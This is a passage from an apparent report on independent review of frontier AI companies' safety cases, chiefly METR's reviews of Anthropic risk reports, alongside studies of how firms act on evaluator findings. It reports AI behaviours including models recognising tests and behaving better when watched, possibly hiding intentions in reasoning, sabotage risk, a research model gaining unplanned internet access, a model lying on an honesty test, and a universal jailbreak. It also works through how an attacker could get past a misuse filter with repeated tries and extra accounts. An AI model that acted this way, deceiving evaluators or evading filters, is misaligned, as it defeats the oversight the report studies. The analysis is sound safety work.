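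METR stands by its conclusions despite these concessions, which mostly favoured the companies and so give little reason to doubt the worrying part of the result. The reassuring part is easier to doubt because it rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first answer in the 2025 pilot shows that a company can be wrong about its own training. METR did have other evidence, including its own experiments on how misleading a model's reasoning can be.

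### Singapore's trial of deployed applications

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test ordinary products built with AI models. The pilot matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations deploying such products in ten industries, according to Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*. The participants came from nine places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*, and the organisers published the results on 29 May.

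The organisers of the pilot in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* decided in advance that each product had to use at least one large language model or similar system, and be live or on its way to release. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the product. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, and run technical tests rather than check whether staff had followed a process.

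The main lesson was that a good result for a model doesn't show that a product built on it is reliable. An invented answer may be tolerable in a staff helpdesk but not in a hospital, and a product can also fail because of the data and other systems connected to it. TechNode Global reported that participants found it hard to narrow a long list of possible risks down to the right tests for one product. The organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout, and according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

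The pilot's stated aims were to inform testing standards, help build a market for outside testing and guide the development of testing software. It showed that outside firms could test real products within a few months, but it wasn't designed to measure how many faults they missed.

### Volunteers, low stakes and safe systems

All three pilots relied on volunteers, and companies that volunteer may be more careful or more confident than the rest. The four in METR's pilot were among the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. Outsiders can't tell whether the other eight declined, left silently or were never invited. The results from the four don't show whether monitoring at the other eight is better or worse.

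Low stakes can also make a process look better than it would be in use. Opus 4 had been on the market for months when METR began its official review, so METR's objections could not delay the launch and Anthropic could easily concede a point. If a release depended on the review, managers might resist the same objection, limit the reviewers' questions or choose a friendlier reviewer. Low stakes could also make a process look worse, because staff may not bother to gather evidence that nobody needs yet. That was probably not a serious problem for Anthropic, given the effort it made, but a company that treated its pilot as a formality might conclude that the method doesn't work.

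The hardest problem to fix is that pilots seldom involve a dangerous system. Careful and careless reviewers will both usually approve a harmless model, so an approval or a release with no flags does little to show whether the review works. METR's agreement that Opus 4 posed little risk is therefore weak evidence about the review. The error about training is stronger evidence, because METR's questions uncovered a mistake Anthropic had made.

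Organisers could learn more from a pilot by including a model with a planted flaw. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of recorded misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because the examples did not closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. Anthropic later filled part of this gap by using planted saboteurs to test the kind of pre-release audit that the pilot had used as evidence.

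### Access and templates

A pilot can make later assessments easier even if it provides little evidence about detection. Bowman recalls that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for, which files to share and what kind of answers to give. A company that faced those questions for the first time with a launch pending would have a strong reason to skip the outside review.

Later work built on some of the pilots. Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with its policy, and its February 2026 risk report reused routes from the pilot, including sabotage at other AI developers and in governments. Lessons from Singapore's pilot became the basis for a testing guide for businesses, according to IMDA (2025). The organisers also turned that pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*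 (2026).

Reports based on a template can also repeat its omissions. METR thought Anthropic's list put too little emphasis on the chance that a model might steer safety researchers towards the wrong questions, as opposed to doing the work badly. If staff reuse a list without checking what it leaves out, each new report could have the same gap and still look complete.

Reviewers' access has improved unevenly. Anthropic had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), although it removed nothing and METR expected different terms in future. The next month, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had extensive non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. METR agreed that catastrophic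 risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

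## Adversarial review of safety cases

METR's questions about Anthropic's 2025 pilot report exposed a mistaken belief among staff about a model's training. An adversarial reviewer deliberately looks for flaws like this in a safety case, whether or not its conclusion turns out to be true.

### Claims, inferences and evidence

The reviewer starts by restating the safety case as a set of claims, the evidence for each claim, and the inferences that connect the two. Companies often mix all three in ordinary prose, so this step alone can expose a gap. The reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust a piece of evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound.

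Suppose a company claims that novices can't get meaningful help with biological weapons from its released model. Its evidence is that a filter blocked 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. The company infers that a filter this good will stop a novice who means harm.

If a safety case claims that a released model won't give dangerous help, a reviewer could try to rebut the claim by getting such help from the model. If that worked, the claim would be false, however good the rest of the argument looked.

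The reviewer could also undermine the evidence. Suppose 600 of the test requests were rewordings of requests that engineers had used to train the filter. If the filter blocked all 600, it blocked only 380 of the 400 new requests, or 95 percent. The company's figure of 98 percent was accurate, but it overstates how well the filter handles new requests.

The inference also has a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If the filter has a 95 percent chance of blocking each request, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has a 51 percent chance of getting at least one request through (1 − 0.95¹⁴). One answer may not be enough to help a novice, so the reviewer would also want to know how many a novice needs.

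The company can respond with more evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim, and the reviewer can attack the response as well. Suppose the company suspends any account after three blocked requests. An attacker with one account has a 14 percent chance of getting anything past the filter (1 − 0.95³). With five accounts, the chance rises to 54 percent, so the argument depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. The reviewer lists the use of multiple accounts as an open defeater until the company supplies evidence on how hard they are to open. An open defeater means that the company has not yet shown that the model is safe, not that the model is dangerous.

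Real arguments are much longer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, several with subclaims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support it: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes from each line only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

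A reviewer would therefore ask how independent the four lines are. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20 percent chance that a model has such a flaw, and each of two lines of evidence is four times as likely if the model has no such flaw. The chance falls to about 1.5 percent if the two lines are independent, but only to about 6 percent if the second repeats the first. The lines could overlap if, for example, staff had judged the earlier models with the same tests they used on the new ones.

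Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list of threats is sufficient. The company can hardly prove this, but a reviewer can refute it by finding one important omission. Anthropic also lists four limitations, which are in effect defeaters that its own staff found. One is that models may recognize tests more often than staff believe.

Staff can also miss a defeater for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for misuse. A reviewer who had only the company's previous report would probably have missed the gap too.

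### Fallacies and missing arguments

Experienced safety engineers also make reasoning errors. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined a small set of real safety cases, including arguments about European air traffic control and a proposed nuclear waste repository in Switzerland, and found fallacies in them. They combined these with fallacies from the general study of argument to produce a list of 33, in eight groups, for engineers without training in logic.

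Many fallacies could appear in an AI safety case. A company argues from ignorance if it treats a failure to find danger as proof that there is none. It relies on an unrepresentative sample if it tests a filter only on requests its own staff thought of. If "safe" means "refuses test questions" in the evidence and "cannot help an attacker" in the conclusion, the argument depends on an ambiguous word.

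Greenwell and colleagues chose the cases and judged for themselves what counted as a fallacy, so the study can't show how common such errors are. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. Still, the study is good evidence that professional safety cases can contain errors a reader can find without testing the system.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York, March 2026) finds comparable gaps in research on AI safety cases. Habli was among those who earlier warned that the evidence for safety cases in general is weak. One published template is meant to show that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. In it, the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough, so a reviewer can't test that inference.

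Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of safety cases. AI researchers mostly write them for the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers reduced the danger throughout the design process. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step in that process. They want developers to begin a safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. It would then cover earlier choices, such as whether to change the training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

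This would give reviewers more to attack. It might also answer some AI researchers who criticize safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers already collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's objection applies to documents that developers write afterwards to justify a decision, which engineers call "paper safety".

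They also argue that AI developers can't justify safety cases by pointing to their use in older industries while leaving out the methods those industries use. The point about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the older methods work, and there is little outcome evidence that they do. AI developers may also be unable to copy these methods fully. Engineers choose the shape and material of each part of an engine, but much of a model's behaviour emerges from training without anyone designing it. The criticism also applies more to the research templates than to Anthropic's August report, which includes claims about training and describes a review before staff begin using a model.

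### Calculating confidence

After finding the defeaters, a reviewer still has to judge how much confidence the argument deserves. Some researchers have proposed formulas that calculate confidence in the final claim from numbers the reviewer assigns to each piece of evidence or each step.

In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such techniques. The evidence for a technique was usually an example in which it gave a plausible answer, not an experiment or a study of past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and found that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should rely on such a technique to approve a critical system until researchers have validated it.

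Two much simpler formulas show how a calculation can go wrong. Suppose an argument works only if all ten of its claims are true, and the first formula averages the confidence in each. If nine claims are certain and the tenth is certainly false, the average is 90 percent, although the argument has failed. The second formula multiplies the numbers, which avoids this problem but lets a company appear more confident by explaining less. Twenty claims at 95 percent each give 36 percent, but merging them into five broader claims, also at 95 percent each, gives 77 percent.

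Anthropic mostly uses words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. This avoids false precision, but it makes agreement harder to interpret. A company and its reviewer can both call a risk "low" even if one means one chance in a hundred and the other means one in ten thousand.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

A single reviewer's list of flaws doesn't show how many flaws remain. Two reviewers who work separately can estimate that number from how much their lists overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

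Suppose reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. B found 6 of the 12 flaws that A found, which suggests that B finds about half of all flaws. If B's 10 flaws are half of the total, there are about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 of the estimated 20 undiscovered. This estimate is uncertain because the numbers are small. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from 16 flaws to about 40, so the reviewers may have found everything or missed more than half.

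The method assumes that the flaws A finds are no easier for B to find than the others. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 10 more flaws that a reviewer could find only in training records, and the company shows those records to neither reviewer. Neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 20, but the true number would be 30. Reviewers with similar training can also share blind spots, and reviewers who compare notes before finishing will produce lists that overlap too much. If A looks only at the biology and B only at the statistics, their lists will overlap little and the estimate will be too high.

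The count also gives every flaw equal weight, although one unseen flaw might matter more than the other 19 together. The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two competent reviewers produce long lists of flaws with little in common, the company has good reason to pay for a third reviewer.

AI models could make additional reviews much cheaper. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. But Claude may share some of the assumptions of the people who trained it, and the assessment it reviewed covered the risk from Claude models. Agreement between Claude and a human reviewer would therefore be weaker evidence that no flaws were missed than agreement between two separate outside teams.

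### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. The amount it could see, and Anthropic's power over what it published, varied widely.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's rights over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | METR's summary does not say |
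| May | Automated-research section of the February risk report | The section, other non-public materials and some information from a previous review | METR's summary does not say |
| October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| November | Automated-research section of the August risk report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

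METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places.

Their main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal whether a model behaves badly. METR thought the model might behave better in tests because it recognised them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. That is good evidence that the assessment didn't catch everything, but a few minor misses don't show how likely it was to miss something serious. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether the model recognises tests and whether it disguises bad intentions in its reasoning.

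METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. A few weeks without major incidents are weak evidence about rare acts of sabotage. Those weeks are better evidence about ability, because many people were using the model and would probably have noticed if it could do far more than Anthropic reported. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model, and neither would a reviewer working before the release.

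Anthropic revised the report, and METR received the new version on 3 March and reviewed it separately. METR expected the public report to change in the same way, but it recommended that people read its review of the original. Publishing the review of the original is useful because readers can't tell from a verdict on the corrected version alone how many problems the company had missed before outsiders looked.

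METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of the argument relied on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Its own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. This error may not have changed the result much, but it made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was, and someone who read only the summary would have been unlikely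 to catch it.

METR also found that Anthropic's reasoning did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before being able to automate it fully. Even a perfect survey showing that the model could not replace researchers would not have ruled this out.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that the model was incapable of research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields.

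The May review shows why a reviewer should judge an argument and its conclusion separately. Anthropic would have appeared to pass if METR had published only its view of the risk, and readers might have thought the model was dangerous if they had seen only its view of the argument. As in March, part of the support came from experience after the release, so Anthropic's written case was weaker than it needed to be at the time of the decision.

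METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and reviewed the planned changes, which did not solve the main problem. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

### From one document to internal data

Anthropic published its next risk report in August and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the section on that risk for METR in October. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report. After comments from Anthropic, METR made small changes to the review's wording and methodology but not to its conclusions.

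A reviewer who has only the report can find a missing step or a conclusion that is too strong for its evidence. Undermining defeaters, such as a miscounted survey answer or a mistaken statement about training, are much harder to find because the reviewer has to compare the report with the records behind it. The October review was therefore a weaker check than the others, even though Anthropic removed nothing from it. Some evaluators also test a company's monitoring from the inside, which can reveal weaknesses that no document mentions.

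Anthropic was already giving METR more access for a different project. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If two of these organisations reviewed the same argument separately, they could use the overlap between their findings to estimate what both had missed.

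*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for its November work. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and measurements from training, and could interview the researchers who understood them. It did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

METR used this access for two publications, one of which was its review of the August report. In that review, METR rated the risk as low but thought the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

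The possibility that Anthropic left out in February was now central. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's July policy. A company reaches it when its models improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

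In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

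This is one of the clearest results from the four reviews. The public statement may have matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. METR could find the difference only because it saw both versions. By the time METR published its review, the public version had been out for almost 12 weeks.

### A threshold that evidence could not settle

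The other November publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that these staff would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

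METR could show some of its evidence. An index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase by October, but called this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty.

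Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. That reading doesn't fit once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An outsider who had carefully reviewed everything Anthropic had released could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about the pace of progress.

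People still disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text, thought it had. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The difference between these views is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement.

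*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay from September, had warned that talk of verifying and auditing AI companies was premature. Companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The November result supports part of this argument. A factor of two is far more precise than "low" or "somewhat unlikely", yet a team with months of unusual access could not say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below it. But the review still exposed the difference between the public and private reports, so reviewers can find useful defeaters before the science of measurement is mature.

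### The redacted evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

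Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If the redacted material explains how to improve models faster, publishing it could increase the danger that METR was trying to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and a reader can't tell how much each motive contributed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the existing ones were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the investigation.

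The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so a second expert might have read it differently. Without seeing the evidence, outsiders can check METR's reasoning about the benchmark index but not the judgements that most influenced its conclusions. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

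Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November asking to see the full text. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information, which the company considers highly commercially sensitive. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and was still assessing the trade-off.

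Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that a company could still share them privately with a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. Byrne added that the refusal strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

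The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked the text. A leak is a real risk, and members of a parliamentary committee may not have the expertise to interpret measurements from AI training. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting the committee choose a second technical team, bound to secrecy, to examine the evidence and report whether it agrees with METR.

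## Whether findings change what companies do

METR found errors in Anthropic's safety arguments, but a finding reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. An outsider can check whether that happened by following the finding through four steps. Testers report a specific problem in a specific model, and the company acknowledges it. The company then changes something, such as the model, a filter, the list of people with access or the release date. Somebody then repeats the test to check whether the change worked.

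Public documents often report a finding without saying what the company did about it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK AI Security Institute attacked the company's GPT-5.5 model. They found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got the model to answer the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI draws a lesson about how to test safeguards but mentions no fix in the post. It may have made one and described it elsewhere, so a researcher would have to search further before concluding that nothing changed.

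A company can also make a change that doesn't fully work. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025, but an 11-month gap in its filters began at the same time and affected conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Someone who read only the record of the decision to activate the protections would have thought the change was complete.

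Judging a finding's effect also requires knowing what the company would have done without it. If the company had already planned to retrain the model, an outside finding may have changed nothing. The best evidence would be a plan dated before the finding, but outsiders rarely see such plans.

### What happened to 211 adverse findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues tried to trace such findings across the industry in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, the most capable ones available.

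The researchers then narrowed the list to adverse findings, which they defined as empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own public safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, of which 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. Using the developers' frameworks as the standard was fair to them because those frameworks already treated such hazards as serious.

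For each of the 179, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response. The company had to have made a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to have documented the change publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A promise to look into the problem would not count, and neither would an unannounced fix or a new filter announced without mentioning the finding.

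The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. They found signs that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent figure does not mean that companies ignored 86 percent of the findings. Let a be the share of findings that led a company to act, and q the share of those actions that the company documented and attributed. The study measured the product of the two:

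a × q = 25/179, or about 14 percent

Companies acted on 14 percent of findings if they documented every action, 28 percent if they documented half, and 56 percent if they documented a quarter. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they documented, so the study can't show whether the industry ignores most findings or fixes many of them without documenting the fixes.

Companies have ordinary reasons to say little. A detailed description of a fix can help attackers, and an admission of fault can create legal risk. Evaluators may also agree to keep their work private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, assumes that evaluators would share their full findings with the company's staff before publishing anything. One of its disclosure options is to publish nothing, not even that an assessment took place. *Unmitigated?*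 (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, warns that it probably underestimates what these companies do because it relies on public documents.

Silence is still some evidence of inaction. If a company publicises half its fixes, silence is twice as likely when it hasn't acted as when it has. A documented response may also not have worked. Casper and colleagues require a documented change but not proof that anyone repeated the test, so fewer than 25 of the significant findings may have led to an effective fix that the public can confirm.

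Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for giving evaluators access, requiring companies to respond, and verifying and following up on what the companies do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a way to do this without publishing secrets. The evaluator would send its full report, including confidential material, to both the company and the body that oversees evaluators. It would also publish a statement of what it assessed, the overall result and the limitations. The oversight body could then count silent fixes to get the missing estimate of q.

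### Decisions to hold back or pause

Companies have sometimes restricted a model or stopped work because of a danger. Such a decision is stronger evidence that a framework works if the framework's own tests prompted it than if an accident did, because a framework is supposed to catch hazards before anything goes wrong.

The May 2025 activation is one of the clearer cases of a framework's own rule leading to action. In February 2026, OpenAI similarly classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity and said it was activating the safeguards for that level. Critics dispute whether it activated all of them.

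Anthropic's decision not to release a model it calls Model 2 is harder to interpret. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) that the model appeared more powerful than the company's top Mythos models, and that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company might have kept the model back because it was too dangerous, because releasing it could speed up competitors, or because it was specialised for internal work. The decision would be good evidence for the framework only if danger was the reason. Anthropic still planned to use the model internally, so the decision did not remove the risk of sabotage inside the company.

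Anthropic held a formal review before staff began using Model 2, and as a precaution it first deployed the model only in parts of the company with better controls. This change was modest, but it came from an assessment made before any harm. By contrast, when Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating in August, it cited recent cybersecurity incidents, although Mowshowitz notes that the company still thought its arguments probably supported the lower rating.

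OpenAI went further and stopped some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model using rewards, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The pause came a month after the incident involving Hugging Face, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. The second pause had a clearer cause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

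The September pause therefore followed an incident, not a test result that crossed a capability threshold. It shows that OpenAI's managers will accept a costly delay after something goes wrong, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept one in response to a warning. The company described specific changes that an outsider could test. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and says a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

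### Disputes over whether a rule applied

A company can also avoid acting on a finding by deciding that its rule doesn't apply. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several alleged cases tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

In the simplest case, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts as an agent. xAI's reason would be more convincing if the framework had included an exception for coding models before the test. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the release could not have breached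 it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose after the law took effect. Critics said the model's cybersecurity rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

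OpenAI's reading is a problem in practice because the company also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If a safeguard applies only to models with an ability that nobody can measure reliably, a model could have the ability without triggering the safeguard.

If the critics are right, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. But Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model ships. The state could seek a penalty afterwards, but the $1 million maximum is tiny for a company that investors valued at $730 billion.

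Google faced a similar complaint the same month. Its framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released an updated Deep Think, a mode for difficult reasoning, which scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said the earlier evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run extra tests that supported the launch.

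Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with a separate model report, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Google may have tested the new version adequately, but outsiders had no published results to check.

Anthropic reduced its legal exposure differently, by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, so breaking or weakening them would probably not breach the state's requirement to comply with the framework.

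### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic has also rewritten several of its rules. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates each revision since 2023 and usually gives a reason. The table lists changes that narrowed or loosened a requirement, along with what was happening at the time.

| Date of change | New rule | Anthropic's reason | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
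| October 2024 | The ability to copy itself and adapt on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | At the level first chosen, the ability did not warrant those safeguards | First major revision after a year of use |
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones | Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late |
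| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and this barely affects the main threats | Anthropic first applied the standard that month |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards | Pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said a research threshold was getting hard to rule out |
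| May 2026 | The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns replacing scarce experts | This better matches the threat of concern | Anthropic published its next risk report in August |
| July 2026 | The research threshold requires faster progress overall, not just a large contribution from AI | The threshold should catch progress that feeds on itself | A week before the date to which the August risk report applies |

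Other revisions made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons programmes in March 2025. In July 2026 it also added a requirement to disclose when it redacts a risk report. The revisions therefore went in both directions, but several loosened a rule shortly before it might have restricted the company.

The February change had the largest effect on decisions. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It may still choose to pause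 in other situations.

On 10 February, two weeks before the new policy took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's fourth-level threshold for AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. A critic could reasonably infer that the company dropped the promise because it might soon have had to keep it.

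Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gives a more sympathetic account in his essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He explains that the original idea was to make companies work urgently on safeguards by making further progress depend on them. But he says the rules also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He does not think Anthropic gave in to this pressure and made unreasonable judgements.

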